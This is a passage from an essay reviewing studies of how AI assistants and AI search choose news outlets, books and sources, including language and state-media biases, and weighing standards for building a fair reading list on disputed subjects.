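The researchers also listed 68 outlets that had partnerships with OpenAI. GPT-4o mini ranked these outlets higher and gave them more places than the other systems did. This could reflect favouritism, but partners may also let OpenAI's search tool read articles that other publishers block. A partnership didn't guarantee prominence. *The Guardian* announced one in February 2025 but was less prominent in the models' lists than on Google News.

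Minici and colleagues repeated the requests with descriptions of the reader's age, sex, wealth and politics, and found no significant difference in the choice of outlets. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) likewise found that a user's political ideology had no consistent effect on which sources assistants cited. The wording of a question may therefore matter more than who asks it.

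Later studies also find narrow selections. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 49,207 requests about news events, four language models returned a less diverse set of news sources than three search engines. The results varied with the user's language and location.

In *WildSEEK* (2026), Ceron, Baumann and colleagues tested newer models on real users' questions. On questions that called for judgment or comparison, GPT-5.4 retrieved pages from 1,338 different sites, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 6,602 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 10,033. GPT-5.4's retrievals were also the least evenly spread across sites. Part of the gap may come from how many pages each model retrieves, but GPT-4o mini, also from OpenAI, had the narrowest selection per subject in the earlier audit.

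In both studies, the GPT model that used a narrow selection of sources did well on source quality. Among GPT-5.4's sources that provided information, 76 percent had a high credibility rating, compared with 72 percent for Claude and 70 percent for Gemini. A small set of respected outlets can score well on credibility while leaving out dissenting publications. The credibility ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, so they share the limits of that website's judgments.

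### Encyclopedias, forums and critical pages

Assistants also differ in the kinds of sites they use. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real Google queries to several systems and classified the sites they cited. The systems included GPT-4o mini with web search, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results), and Perplexity's search with the Grok 4.1 model.

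| Share of cited sites | GPT-4o mini with search | Google AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok 4.1 | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference | 27.3% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| News | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Government and institutions | 7.0% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| Video | 6.9% | 3.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% |

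The hundred sites that GPT-4o mini cited most often had a 25 percent overlap with the hundred most common in Google's ordinary results, compared with 68 percent for AI Overviews. Asking a second assistant may therefore bring in different sites, even though models from different companies tend to pick the same papers when choosing from the same set.

A citation doesn't show how much an assistant used a page. Huang and colleagues compared the summaries with the text of the cited pages and found that AI Overviews drew much less on forums and social media than on the other pages it cited. AI Overviews and Perplexity both drew less on pages with a negative tone, while GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference by tone. If critical reviews tend to sound negative, summaries from those two could understate objections that the search had found.

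There are reasons to be cautious about that. A negative tone can come from a sad subject as easily as from criticism. The researchers also scored each page by its best-matching passage, which favours long pages because they have more passages to match. When they averaged over all passages instead, this advantage shrank substantially. Page length may also partly explain Wikipedia's apparent advantage in the summaries, since its articles are often long.

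The queries date from around 2018, and many are about sport, music or television. The study didn't measure political leaning. On a contested topic, relying on encyclopedias could even help, because their articles often describe several positions and list works that defend them. But a newcomer would miss objections that appear only in forums.

### Choosing posts from a fixed pool

In the audits of real search systems, it is hard to tell whether the search engine or the model narrowed the selection. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) removed the search engine by giving models a fixed set of social media posts. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each chose ten posts from every random batch of 100, drawn from Twitter/X, Bluesky or Reddit.

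The researchers' six prompts asked for popular, engaging, informative or controversial posts, posts of general interest, or simply a ranking. They ran each combination of model, platform and prompt 100 times, and the models produced 5,400 lists containing 54,000 picks. The paper reports 540,000 simulated selections, but that is the number of posts shown to the models.

All three models favored posts with high polarization scores. This tendency was nearly as strong with the instruction "Rank these posts" as with prompts for controversial posts, and much weaker with prompts for popular posts. Leaving out the criteria therefore didn't produce a neutral selection.

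However, the score may not measure polarization very well. The same classifier supplied the scores and the topic labels, and the two are closely related. The average scores on Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit were 0.45, 0.80 and 0.82, while news and social concerns accounted for 45, 78 and 82 percent of posts. The models may simply have selected posts about public affairs over posts about daily life.

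All three models chose posts that were more toxic than average when asked for engaging ones, and less toxic posts when asked for informative ones. The prompt made the most difference for Claude and the least for GPT-4o mini.

On Twitter/X, the models also favoured left-leaning authors, although they saw only the text of each post. Two other language models had inferred the authors' politics from their profiles and posts, leaving 37 percent unclassified. Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9 percent of the available posts and about 27 percent of the chosen ones, while the right-leaning share fell from 43.4 to about 39 percent. Right-leaning authors remained the largest group, although according to the paper the selections "systematically invert the platform's political composition".

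The lean to the left appeared across companies but varied with the prompt. It was largest for prompts that asked for controversial posts and nearly disappeared for those that asked for popular ones. The researchers suggest that the models responded to features of the posts, such as topic, that differ between left- and right-leaning authors, rather than to the authors' politics.

GPT-4o mini was also in the news audit, where it leaned right. The two results are compatible because the baselines differ. The posts came from a pool with many right-leaning authors, while the news audit used Google News, and Minici and colleagues cite earlier research that found a left-leaning bias in Google's choice of news. A selection can be to the right of Google News and still be to the left of the posts on a particular social network.

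The experiment is also closer to choosing among search results than to recommending books. The researchers cut posts to 200 characters, so the models had to judge them from a sentence or two. Search results also show short extracts, whereas a model that recommends a book may know its author, reviews and reputation.

### What each study counts as balance

| Study | What it measures | What it can miss |
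|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Whether an answer has statements on both sides | A single objection in a long case for one side |
| Minici and colleagues | Number of outlets, how evenly they appear, and their average leaning | Many outlets that take the same position |
| Huang and colleagues | The kinds of site cited | Different kinds of site that agree |
| Pagan and colleagues | Whether the picks resemble the available posts | A pool that was lopsided to begin with |

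Only the first of these measures covers positions, and it covers those in the assistant's answer rather than those in the works the assistant recommends. An answer could describe both sides fairly and still recommend books from only one.

The other measures can give the wrong list a higher score. Suppose someone asks what to read about race and American prisons. A list with *The New Jim Crow* and its usual companions by Davis, Coates and Foucault includes four authors from two countries and several kinds of writing. A list with only *The New Jim Crow* and Forman's *Locking Up Our Own* has less variety, but it would introduce the reader to a disagreement that the longer list leaves out.

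## How the language and country of the question change the sources

Nearly all the experiments described so far used English prompts. Someone who writes a prompt in Indonesian or Arabic asking for books could get works from that language's literature, or the English canon in translation.

In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) translated the request "Please list 10 books for me" into other languages and gave it to three OpenAI models. They then counted how many of the ten books belonged to the culture of the request's language.

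| Language of the request | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Chinese | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Russian | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Korean | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| French | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Japanese | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| German | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Arabic | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Italian | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Indonesian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each score comes from a single list. But when the researchers ran GPT-4 three more times, English again averaged almost 9, and no other language averaged more than 2.

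The Indonesian list from text-davinci-003, the earliest of the three models, had *Don Quixote* and nine works written in English, such as *Hamlet* and *Frankenstein*. Six of the ten are also among the ten titles that Toro Isaza and Kopp's models named most often in English. The German list from text-davinci-003 had only one German work, Goethe's *Faust*, and most of the others were by Homer, Virgil, Dante, Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and Proust. A low score can therefore mean a European canon rather than an English one. Several titles in the Arabic list seem to be invented, including *The Bright Lamp*, attributed to Charles Dickens.

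A low score isn't necessarily a fault, because the request didn't mention any culture and a German reader may want to read Tolstoy. The contrast with English is better evidence of bias. If the models had been listing world literature, the English lists would have had more foreign books too.

These models are long out of date, and no one seems to have repeated the test with current ones. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the evidence it reviewed as mostly English-centric. Newer results from related tasks suggest that the problem persists. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that models favoured American options when recommending things like hotel chains and running shoes. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), models estimated social norms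 in 16 societies, and prompts in the local language made them only modestly more accurate.

A model could leave out local works for at least three reasons. It may have been trained on too little text in the language, it may list English works even when it can name local ones, or the index it searches may not include the local works.

### Missing knowledge or English by default

Wang and colleagues also tried starting each request with "In the culture of" and the name of the language. ChatGPT's average score in the other languages rose from 1.4 to 9.9 out of 10. This average covers eight categories, including holidays and songs as well as books. For these widely spoken languages, the model could mostly give suitable answers but didn't do so by default.

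The name mattered, because the average was only 1.1 when the researchers asked ChatGPT to consider the culture associated with the query language without saying which language it was. Asking in English for a "global" canon had a similarly weak effect. Listing ten famous works from a major literature is also an easy test. A model could pass it and still be unable to name much of what French or Korean writers have published on a particular dispute.

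Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, found a similar effect with facts. When a question had several valid answers, such as the nationality of a person with two citizenships, models often answered differently in different languages. Manev asked Google's Gemma 3 such questions in English but told it to take the perspective of someone from a German-, Spanish- or Bulgarian-speaking population. In eight of nine comparisons, its answers moved closer to those it gave when asked in that language.

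For less documented cultures, missing knowledge seems to be a bigger problem than the language of the question. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared prompts in English and in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Six of eight models showed no significant difference in their cultural knowledge scores, because they already had gaps in English. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in Igbo.

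*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) suggests one reason such gaps may last. Many of the tests that developers use to compare models don't depend on knowledge of a particular culture, so developers can raise their scores without adding much text in other languages. Training on more of that text may help. The Chinese company Baidu trained its ERNIE model on comparable amounts of Chinese and English text. Wang and colleagues found that ERNIE scored 7.6 in Chinese, while GPT-4 scored 1.8. Baidu may also have adapted ERNIE to Chinese users in other ways, so the training text may not explain the whole difference.

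### When the same evidence comes in several languages

Search can supply works that a model doesn't know, but the model may still favour the English ones. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested this by changing the language of a source while keeping its content the same:

1. They took questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each with a set of relevant English documents.
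2. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report on each question, with numbered citations. The researchers kept 792 sentences whose citations passed two automatic checks.
3. They gave six other models the question, the documents and one of these sentences, stopping just before the citation number. They recorded whether the model predicted the right number.
4. They repeated this with the cited document translated into each of eight languages, leaving the other documents in English.

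All six models were most accurate when the cited document was in English. The table shows the three largest models and some of the languages.

| Language of the cited document | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Average drop from English, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.0% | 86.2% | 85.9% | n/a |
| French | 76.0% | 79.0% | 77.4% | 8.8 points |
| Chinese | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.1% | 11.1 points |
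| Arabic | 72.6% | 78.4% | 67.3% | 12.8 points |
| Bengali | 65.4% | 77.9% | 68.8% | 18.0 points |
| Swahili | 54.7% | 74.0% | 67.3% | 23.9 points |

Ki and colleagues call this a preference for English, but poor comprehension could produce the same result. A model that reads Swahili badly may not recognize that a Swahili document supports the sentence. Faulty translation is a less likely cause, because the researchers found no meaningful link between translation quality and the size of the drop.

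Another test gave the models one relevant document and one irrelevant one. They made more mistakes when only the relevant document was in a language other than English than when both were in English, and fewer when only the irrelevant one was. The cause may be preference or comprehension, but in either case a worse source in English can displace a useful one in Swahili.

The models seem to favour the user's language, whichever it is, rather than always favouring English. When the researchers translated the questions as well, 28 of 48 combinations of model and language were most accurate with the cited document in the language of the question and the others in English. Ki and colleagues mention earlier research which found that human authors also tend to cite sources in the language they write in.

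This suggests that someone who wants Korean sources should ask in Korean. The evidence is indirect, though, because the documents were translations of English web pages rather than works by Korean authors, and the questions were mostly requests for explanations. All six models were also open models, and newer models have since surpassed them.

### Works that the index leaves out

Changing the prompt won't bring up a work that the search index doesn't contain. *τ-Rec-Books* (2026), a test for AI agents that recommend books, uses a catalogue built from Wikidata, the database connected to Wikipedia. The catalogue includes only books with an English title, so an agent that relied on it could never recommend any others. English appears on 83.2 percent of the records and the United States on 41.5 percent.

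General search engines have much larger indexes, but they also show different sites in different languages. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) took 500 English questions that people had typed into Bing and translated them into Chinese. They sent both versions to Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu, and recorded the sites shown with each AI overview.

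Baidu produced overviews for only 4 percent of the English questions, so the researchers left those out of the comparison of sources.

| | Baidu, Chinese | Google, Chinese | Google, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an overview | 82.0% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Average number of sites per overview | 15.0 | 18.6 | 16.7 |
| Different sites overall | 443 | 2,843 | 2,677 |
| Share of the most-shown site | 27.1% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
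| Gini index | 0.895 | 0.500 | 0.462 |

(The numbers of different sites follow from the overlaps that the paper reports.)

Each Baidu overview showed almost as many sites as a Google overview, but Baidu repeated the same sites across its overviews far more often. Three of the most frequent sites were Baidu's own services, including its encyclopedia, Baidu Baike. The searches all came from Milan, so people in China may see different results.

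Li and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of sites that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. The overlap was 0.034 for Google in Chinese and English, 0.032 for Baidu and Google in Chinese, and 0.008 for Baidu and Google in English. Baidu's list is too short to produce a high score, so the similarity of the first two figures is misleading. Of Baidu's 443 sites, 103 (23 percent) also appeared in Google's Chinese overviews and 25 (6 percent) in the English ones. Google's Chinese and English lists shared 179 sites, about 7 percent of its English sites. By this measure, Baidu overlapped more with Google in Chinese than Google's English list did with its Chinese one.

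The count does exaggerate the difference between languages, because it treats the Chinese and English Wikipedias as separate sites.

The overviews themselves were fairly similar in meaning. The median scores for the three comparisons ranged from 0.701 to 0.813, where 1 is the highest similarity. One likely reason is that 325 of the 500 questions were about general knowledge, and many sites state the same facts. The measure is also rough, because it covered only the beginning of longer answers and might give a high score to two answers that discuss the same subject but disagree. Li and colleagues warn that they measured overlap across all the questions together, so their results don't show how the similarity of two answers relates to the sources behind them.

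It may not matter which sites supplied a quick fact, but someone who wants a reading list will go on to read the sources. Two similar summaries that cite different sources could therefore lead to very different reading.

### News outlets in 77 countries

Even when an assistant cites a country's own publications, it may rely on only a few of them. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) covers news in 77 countries and seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Its main question is whether the systems' citations were concentrated on fewer outlets than readers' visits were.

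The study used Wikipedia and Wikidata to identify the owners of 9,761 news sites. It then calculated the HHI, a measure of concentration, for each country's visits and citations, by outlet and by owner. With shares in percent, the index reaches 10,000 when one owner has everything. In the 42 countries with the best data, the median HHI for visits was 1,715, which is what it would be if about six owners had equal shares of the audience.

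Citations were more concentrated than visits for all five systems in the main dataset. In the median country, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, was 1.23 times as high for Grok's citations as for visits when calculated by outlet, and 2.08 times as high for Gemini's. When calculated by owner, the ratios were 1.11 and 1.79. Some of this concentration may be unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few sources. But the systems' citations were also more similar to one another than their shared tendency to cite popular outlets would explain, and the most-cited outlet was the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries.

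The study compared each country's outlets only with one another, so it doesn't show which countries' outlets lost citations to foreign ones. Its closest evidence is that outlets that publish in English, or are based in countries where much of the press does, received 40.1 percent of the visits but 61.9 percent of the citations. The questions behind those citations were mostly in English, so the gap doesn't show which outlets would be cited if someone asked in Turkish or Vietnamese.

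Carragher used a smaller dataset of real users' questions, about 40 percent of them not in English. When people asked in a country's main language, 16.7 percent of the citations to that country's outlets were to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0 percent when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference.

Across 16 countries, the systems cited state-controlled outlets about in proportion to their share of visits, and cited commercial outlets of similar size much less, which isn't quite the same as favouring state media. In Russia, state outlets received 22 percent of the citations, less than their 29 percent of visits. The data are limited, and the effect was not significant in a test that treated each country as one observation.

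### Local sources under state control

Where a government controls the press, sources in the local language may reflect the government's views more than the public's. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found signs that such material already affects models' answers.

Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for wording from news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is about 41 times the number that came from the Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites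 would still keep most of the copies.

The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other state-controlled news about the same subjects, or on ordinary Chinese web text, had a weaker effect.

They also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the one from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government in 75.3 percent of cases. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50 percent.

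The pattern extends beyond China. Among 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models were more favourable to the governments of countries with a less free press when asked in that language than when asked in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and outsiders can't confirm the cause without seeing the companies' training text. People who write in Chinese may also view China more favourably than people who write in English for reasons unrelated to state media, and English isn't a neutral baseline.

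Waight and colleagues studied the tone of answers, not the choice of books, but a request in Chinese for books on Chinese politics could likewise bring up more of the works that the state promotes. Asking in both languages would probably be better than switching from English to Chinese. The answers would probably draw on mostly different sites, and the English answers could include books that censors have kept off the Chinese web.

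## What a fair reading list on a disputed subject would contain

Searching in several languages turns up more works, but a reading list has room for only a few, so someone has to decide which positions to represent. A list-maker can apply at least four standards: give each position space in proportion to its support among informed people, give every serious position equal space, deliberately include neglected authors and languages, or fit the list to the reader's purpose and disclose the criteria. These standards often lead to different books.

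### Room in proportion to informed opinion

Wikipedia's editors call this standard due weight. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the English edition's neutrality policy, under which editors should explain major points of view, "giving due weight for their prominence". Editors judge prominence by reliable sources, not by how popular a view is with the public. They generally leave out the views of tiny minorities, so the article on the Earth doesn't mention people who think it is flat.

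Newcomers to a subject can't tell which disputes are still open. If two of the four books on a list defend a position that hardly any expert holds, they will reasonably conclude that experts are split.

In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger objects that due weight depends on first deciding which sources are reliable, and that people with different worldviews decide this differently. He says, for example, that editors banned mention of the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, or called it a conspiracy theory, even though scientists were seriously discussing it by 2021. Sanger wants articles to avoid taking sides even when one side dominates academia. But he accepts that an encyclopedia can't cover every view, because "there are many cranks in the world". He therefore needs a cut-off too, and disagrees with the editors about where to put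 it.

Due weight is also hard to apply to a short list. An encyclopedia can give a small minority one sentence, but a reading list has to include a whole work or leave it out. A position held by a share p of experts should get n × p of the n places. At 5 percent, it should get a quarter of a place on a list of five, which rounds to zero. With two positions, the smaller one needs the support of 10 percent of experts to get a place on a list of five, but only 2 percent on a list of 25.

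### Equal room for each serious position

On some questions, a position's popularity is poor evidence that it is right, so a reader deciding such a question needs to see the strongest case for each position. In another essay, Sanger argues that neutral writers should present every main view sympathetically, with its "most convincing arguments, evidence, and representatives". A reading list should therefore include the best advocate of each position, though Sanger concedes that giving each one equal space isn't always fair.

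When the evidence strongly favours one side, giving both sides equal room creates false balance, the impression that a settled question is still open. *A dangerous balancing act* describes how this happened with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1998 the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield published a paper that speculated about a link with autism. Science writers thought the evidence was weak and gave the story little attention. Activists then took it to journalists with no scientific training and urged them to report "both sides". By 2000, a tenth of all science stories in the UK were related to the vaccine, and journalists who didn't specialize in science wrote over 80 percent of them.

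*Paracetamol in pregnancy* describes the same pattern after a September 2025 announcement about paracetamol and autism, when reports presented President Trump's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equal sides.

Whether a list gives equal room to each side also depends on how the list-maker counts positions. Suppose a list has one place for people who oppose all assisted dying and one for each of three groups who would allow it under different conditions. Every position has equal room, but supporters have three places and opponents have one. The list-maker could reverse this by grouping the supporters together and dividing the opponents by their reasons.

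### Neglected authors and languages

If fame brings more fame, a list based on prominence will leave out works that were neglected before. A list-maker can correct for this only by looking for works that teachers, reviewers and search engines have passed over.

Librarians have rules for balancing a collection. The American Library Association's *Diverse and Inclusive Collections*, last amended in May 2025, says that a balanced collection should aim for equity, which means taking "structural inequalities" and the availability of accurate material into account. It need not include every viewpoint in equal amounts. Librarians should consider self-published works and small presses, look for work by or about underrepresented groups, and stock all the languages their community uses. The association's *Equity, Diversity, Inclusion, and Belonging* adds that libraries must offer all points of view,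 "not just the most popular opinions".

A library has room for thousands of works that readers can browse, but on a list of five, each obscure work displaces another. The publisher Bloomsbury requires 5 to 10 suggestions for further reading in each of its online articles. Contributors should avoid obscure and hard-to-find works and recommend mostly sources in English, with one or two crucial ones in the local language. This helps readers get hold of the books, but it also perpetuates the neglect of lesser-known works.

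Some authors are obscure because their work is poor, and authors from many backgrounds can all defend the same position. This standard therefore works better for finding candidates than for choosing among them.

### The reader's purpose

Two people who ask about the same dispute may need different books. Wikipedia's policy allows for this by letting editors describe a minority view at length in an article about that view, as long as they make the majority view clear.

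A reading list's purpose can also bring in the reader's bias. According to The Logic of Science's *Vaccines and autism* (2026), websites and social media posts have listed papers that supposedly show that vaccines cause autism, and few people examine the papers carefully. Someone who asks an assistant for evidence of a link could get a list like that, made up entirely of real papers. The list would fit the request, and an honest statement of its criteria would not show how weak the papers were.

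Disclosing the selection criteria helps people argue about a reading list. The American Library Association's *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights* makes every library responsible for having a clear written policy on what it collects. The association's *Evaluating Library Collections* lists accuracy, currency, relevancy and community interest as possible criteria. Librarians write the policy before choosing the books, whereas an assistant usually describes its criteria only after making the list, if someone asks.

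### Three disputes

The standards differ most clearly when applied to particular subjects. Specialists in each field could improve on these examples.

| Standard | Vaccines and autism | Euthanasia | Kashmir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due weight | Reviews of the evidence, which find no link | Depends on whose opinion counts | Depends on which country's sources count as reliable |
| Equal room | Half the list argues for a link | As many works for legalization as against it | India's claim, Pakistan's claim and independence get equal room |
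| Neglected authors and languages | Studies from more countries, but also discredited authors unless accuracy counts | Disabled writers and more religious traditions | Works in Urdu, Hindi and Kashmiri |
| Reader's purpose | A review for a parent, or a history of the scare for a journalist | Evidence on existing laws for a legislator, or moral arguments for a student | A short history for a newcomer, or documents for a researcher |

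For vaccines and autism, giving views due weight clearly produces the better list. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Vaccines don’t cause autism. Here’s how we know* (2026) describes decades of strong research showing that vaccines don't cause autism.

A list-maker who treats official sources as reliable could now get the question of vaccines and autism wrong. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website in November 2025 to suggest that vaccines might cause autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, August 2026) reported that the US health secretary's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link, while President Trump publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. The claim has become more prominent but no better supported, so a list-maker has to weigh the evidence rather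 than the rank of the people who make the claim.

A list can still acknowledge that the claim exists. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) discusses two alternatives to a balanced debate, which are inviting more advocates of the scientific consensus than deniers or warning the audience beforehand about false balance. A list-maker could likewise include more works from the better-supported side or add a note about where experts stand. A note doesn't take up a place on the list, so it also helps with the rounding problem.

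The list depends heavily on the reader's purpose. A parent deciding about a vaccination may need only one good review. A journalist investigating the MMR vaccine scare should read Wakefield's paper, clearly marked as retracted, and *The Doctor Who Fooled the World*, Brian Deer's account of how he exposed it.

Euthanasia is different because expertise doesn't settle the moral question. Doctors know more than most people about pain relief, and lawyers know more about safeguards, but neither kind of knowledge determines whether helping someone to die is wrong. Even if most doctors were in favour, the opposing books would be no less worth reading. Due weight also gives different results in different countries, since a view that most people hold in one may be rare in another.

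Equal room for both sides suits the moral question about euthanasia better than the factual ones, and one book can sometimes provide it. In *Debating Euthanasia* (2012), Emily Jackson argues for legalization and John Keown argues against it. On factual questions, such as how often doctors break the rules where euthanasia is legal, a list should give more room to the better-supported answer, even if it helps one side of the moral argument.

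The parties to the Kashmir dispute don't share a body of literature from which to calculate a reading list's proportions. India and Pakistan each govern part of the region and claim the part the other governs, and many Kashmiris want independence from both. India has several times as many people as Pakistan, and both have far more than Kashmir, so counting supporters would mostly measure population. Counting scholarly works in English would favour the views of people who publish in English.

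People also dispute which sources are reliable. Sanger says Hindus have complained to him that Wikipedia blacklists Indian outlets that take their side, such as OpIndia and Swarajya, though he can't confirm the complaints without deep study. Excluding an inaccurate outlet is reasonable, but readers who trust it will see the list as one-sided. The balance may also differ by language, because editors' rules vary across Wikipedia's more than two hundred language editions.

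Giving each position equal room works only if the list-maker notices all the positions. Alastair Lamb's *Kashmir: A Disputed Legacy* (1991) questions the Indian account of how the region's ruler joined India in 1947, and Prem Shankar Jha's *Kashmir, 1947* (1996) defends that account against Lamb. The two books introduce the argument between India and Pakistan well, but a reader could finish both and still know little about the case for Kashmiri independence.

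Kashmiris also disagree about which experiences matter most. Basharat Peer's memoir *Curfewed Night* describes growing up amid the insurgency and the Indian military's response, while Rahul Pandita's *Our Moon Has Blood Clots* describes the flight of Hindus from the Kashmir valley. Both are in English, so a list can include local authors without requiring readers to know another language. But a list of only English books would still miss writers who haven't been published in English.

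The right standard seems to depend more on the question than on the topic. Due weight suits questions that evidence can answer, while equal room for the positions informed people defend suits questions of value. Looking for work by neglected authors and in neglected languages helps the list-maker find positions they would otherwise miss. The reader's purpose determines which questions the list must cover, but it shouldn't change how the list presents the evidence.

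### The famous book and its critic

A list that avoided famous works would serve a newcomer badly. People who write about abortion often mention Judith Jarvis Thomson's violinist and expect readers to recognize the example. James Forman's essay on mass incarceration responds to Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow* and is hard to follow for readers who don't know her argument. A famous work is useful even if it is wrong or bad, because other writers assume that their readers know it.

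The same reasoning supports listing a work's best critic alongside it. A newcomer who reads only Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow* can follow references to it but won't know which of its claims other scholars dispute. The reasoning also covers only the works that the debate keeps returning to. One good objection to *The New Jim Crow* will help someone who has the book more than three more well-known books that support it.

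When a list has room for only two works, it should usually include the original and a direct reply. Listing only the critic saves a place, but the reader then has to trust an opponent's summary of the original, and people often misrepresent works they disagree with.

A direct critic isn't always an opponent, however. Forman criticizes Alexander but shares her opposition to the drug war, while Thomson's best-known opponent, Don Marquis, doesn't address her argument. A list with room for a third work could include both a critic and an opponent.

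The rule also requires care when the evidence is lopsided. Pairing every review of vaccine safety with a critique would recreate false balance. But Wakefield's paper is the famous work in that dispute, and pairing it with the research that refuted it gives the reader an accurate picture.

### Rules for sources and rules for answers

Wikipedia has a policy on using sources to decide how much room a view gets in an article, and the American Library Association has rules on which works to acquire. A list-maker can adapt both, though neither was written for a list of five books.

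AI companies' rules mostly concern the wording of answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, says that the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each position and give positions attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". That is close to due weight, but acceptance and evidence can conflict. On factual questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, OpenAI wants the assistant to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support, however many people accept another answer.

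OpenAI says the assistant should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives on moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a stance. The exception is fundamental human rights violations such as slavery, which the assistant should clearly call wrong.

The document's closest guidance on reading lists is its rule against steering users, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". A list with books from only one side could break that rule, but the document gives no criteria for choosing books. Its examples for the objectivity rule are short answers on subjects such as dog adoption, taxes and affirmative action, and none recommends anything to read.

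OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can override the default of objectivity only with an explicit instruction, so that hints don't shift the assistant's stance. A request for "the best books on why rent control fails" could be an explicit request for one side or an ordinary question from someone who assumes the answer. Giving the requested books and one good reply to them would serve both readers. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so its rules aren't evidence of how ChatGPT behaves.

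Anthropic uses a standard closer to giving each view equal room. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company says it trains its Claude models to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". It attributes this principle to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The principle's effect depends on what counts as a political viewpoint. For example, a president's claim about vaccines is political, even though whether it is true is a scientific question.

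Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how evenly it responds to prompts from across the political spectrum. A model would score poorly if it defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 96 percent, though Anthropic has since released newer models. Because the test rates answers rather than recommended works, a model could score well and still recommend books from only one side.

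Anthropic also tested how often the models searched the web when asked about the 2026 US midterm elections, and they did so 92 and 95 percent of the time. The test did not measure which sources they used. Anthropic does choose the source for practical questions about voting in the midterms, through a banner in Claude that directs people to TurboVote, a nonpartisan website.

### A procedure for making the list

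An assistant, or a person using one, could combine the standards in six steps. No one seems to have tested the whole procedure on reading lists, so the evidence for most steps comes from related tasks.

1. Learn the purpose. The list-maker should find out what the reader wants to understand or decide, and which languages they read. Specific requests do change what models select: naming a culture worked well in one experiment, while asking for a "global" canon had little effect in another. These results concern culture, not positions, so they support being specific but don't show that stating a purpose makes a list fairer.

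2. Name the positions before choosing any books. This makes it easier to see when a position has no book, and it separates questions of evidence from questions of value. There is no direct evidence that it helps. An assistant may leave out a position at this stage too, and asking several assistants may not fix that, since mixing models reduced their shared preferences only modestly. An encyclopedia article or a recent review of the debate provides a useful check.

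3. Find the best statement of each position and the best reply to it. The evidence is mixed. Telling models to look for opposing evidence helped several of those that Xiao and Yu tested but made one less accurate, and no one has measured how often a model names a good critic when a user asks for one. Searching for each position separately, in words its supporters would use, should at least avoid a query that favours one side. It may also help to collect a longer list first and then cut it, because models' preferences had a much weaker effect when they could cite most of the papers available.

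4. Search in the languages of the dispute. There is good evidence that this brings up different sources: Google's overviews for the same questions in Chinese and English had few sites in common. But different sources aren't always better ones, particularly where a government controls the press. For Kashmir, a list-maker could search in Urdu, Hindi, Kashmiri and English, then look for translations of the most important works. If none exists, the list can say so.

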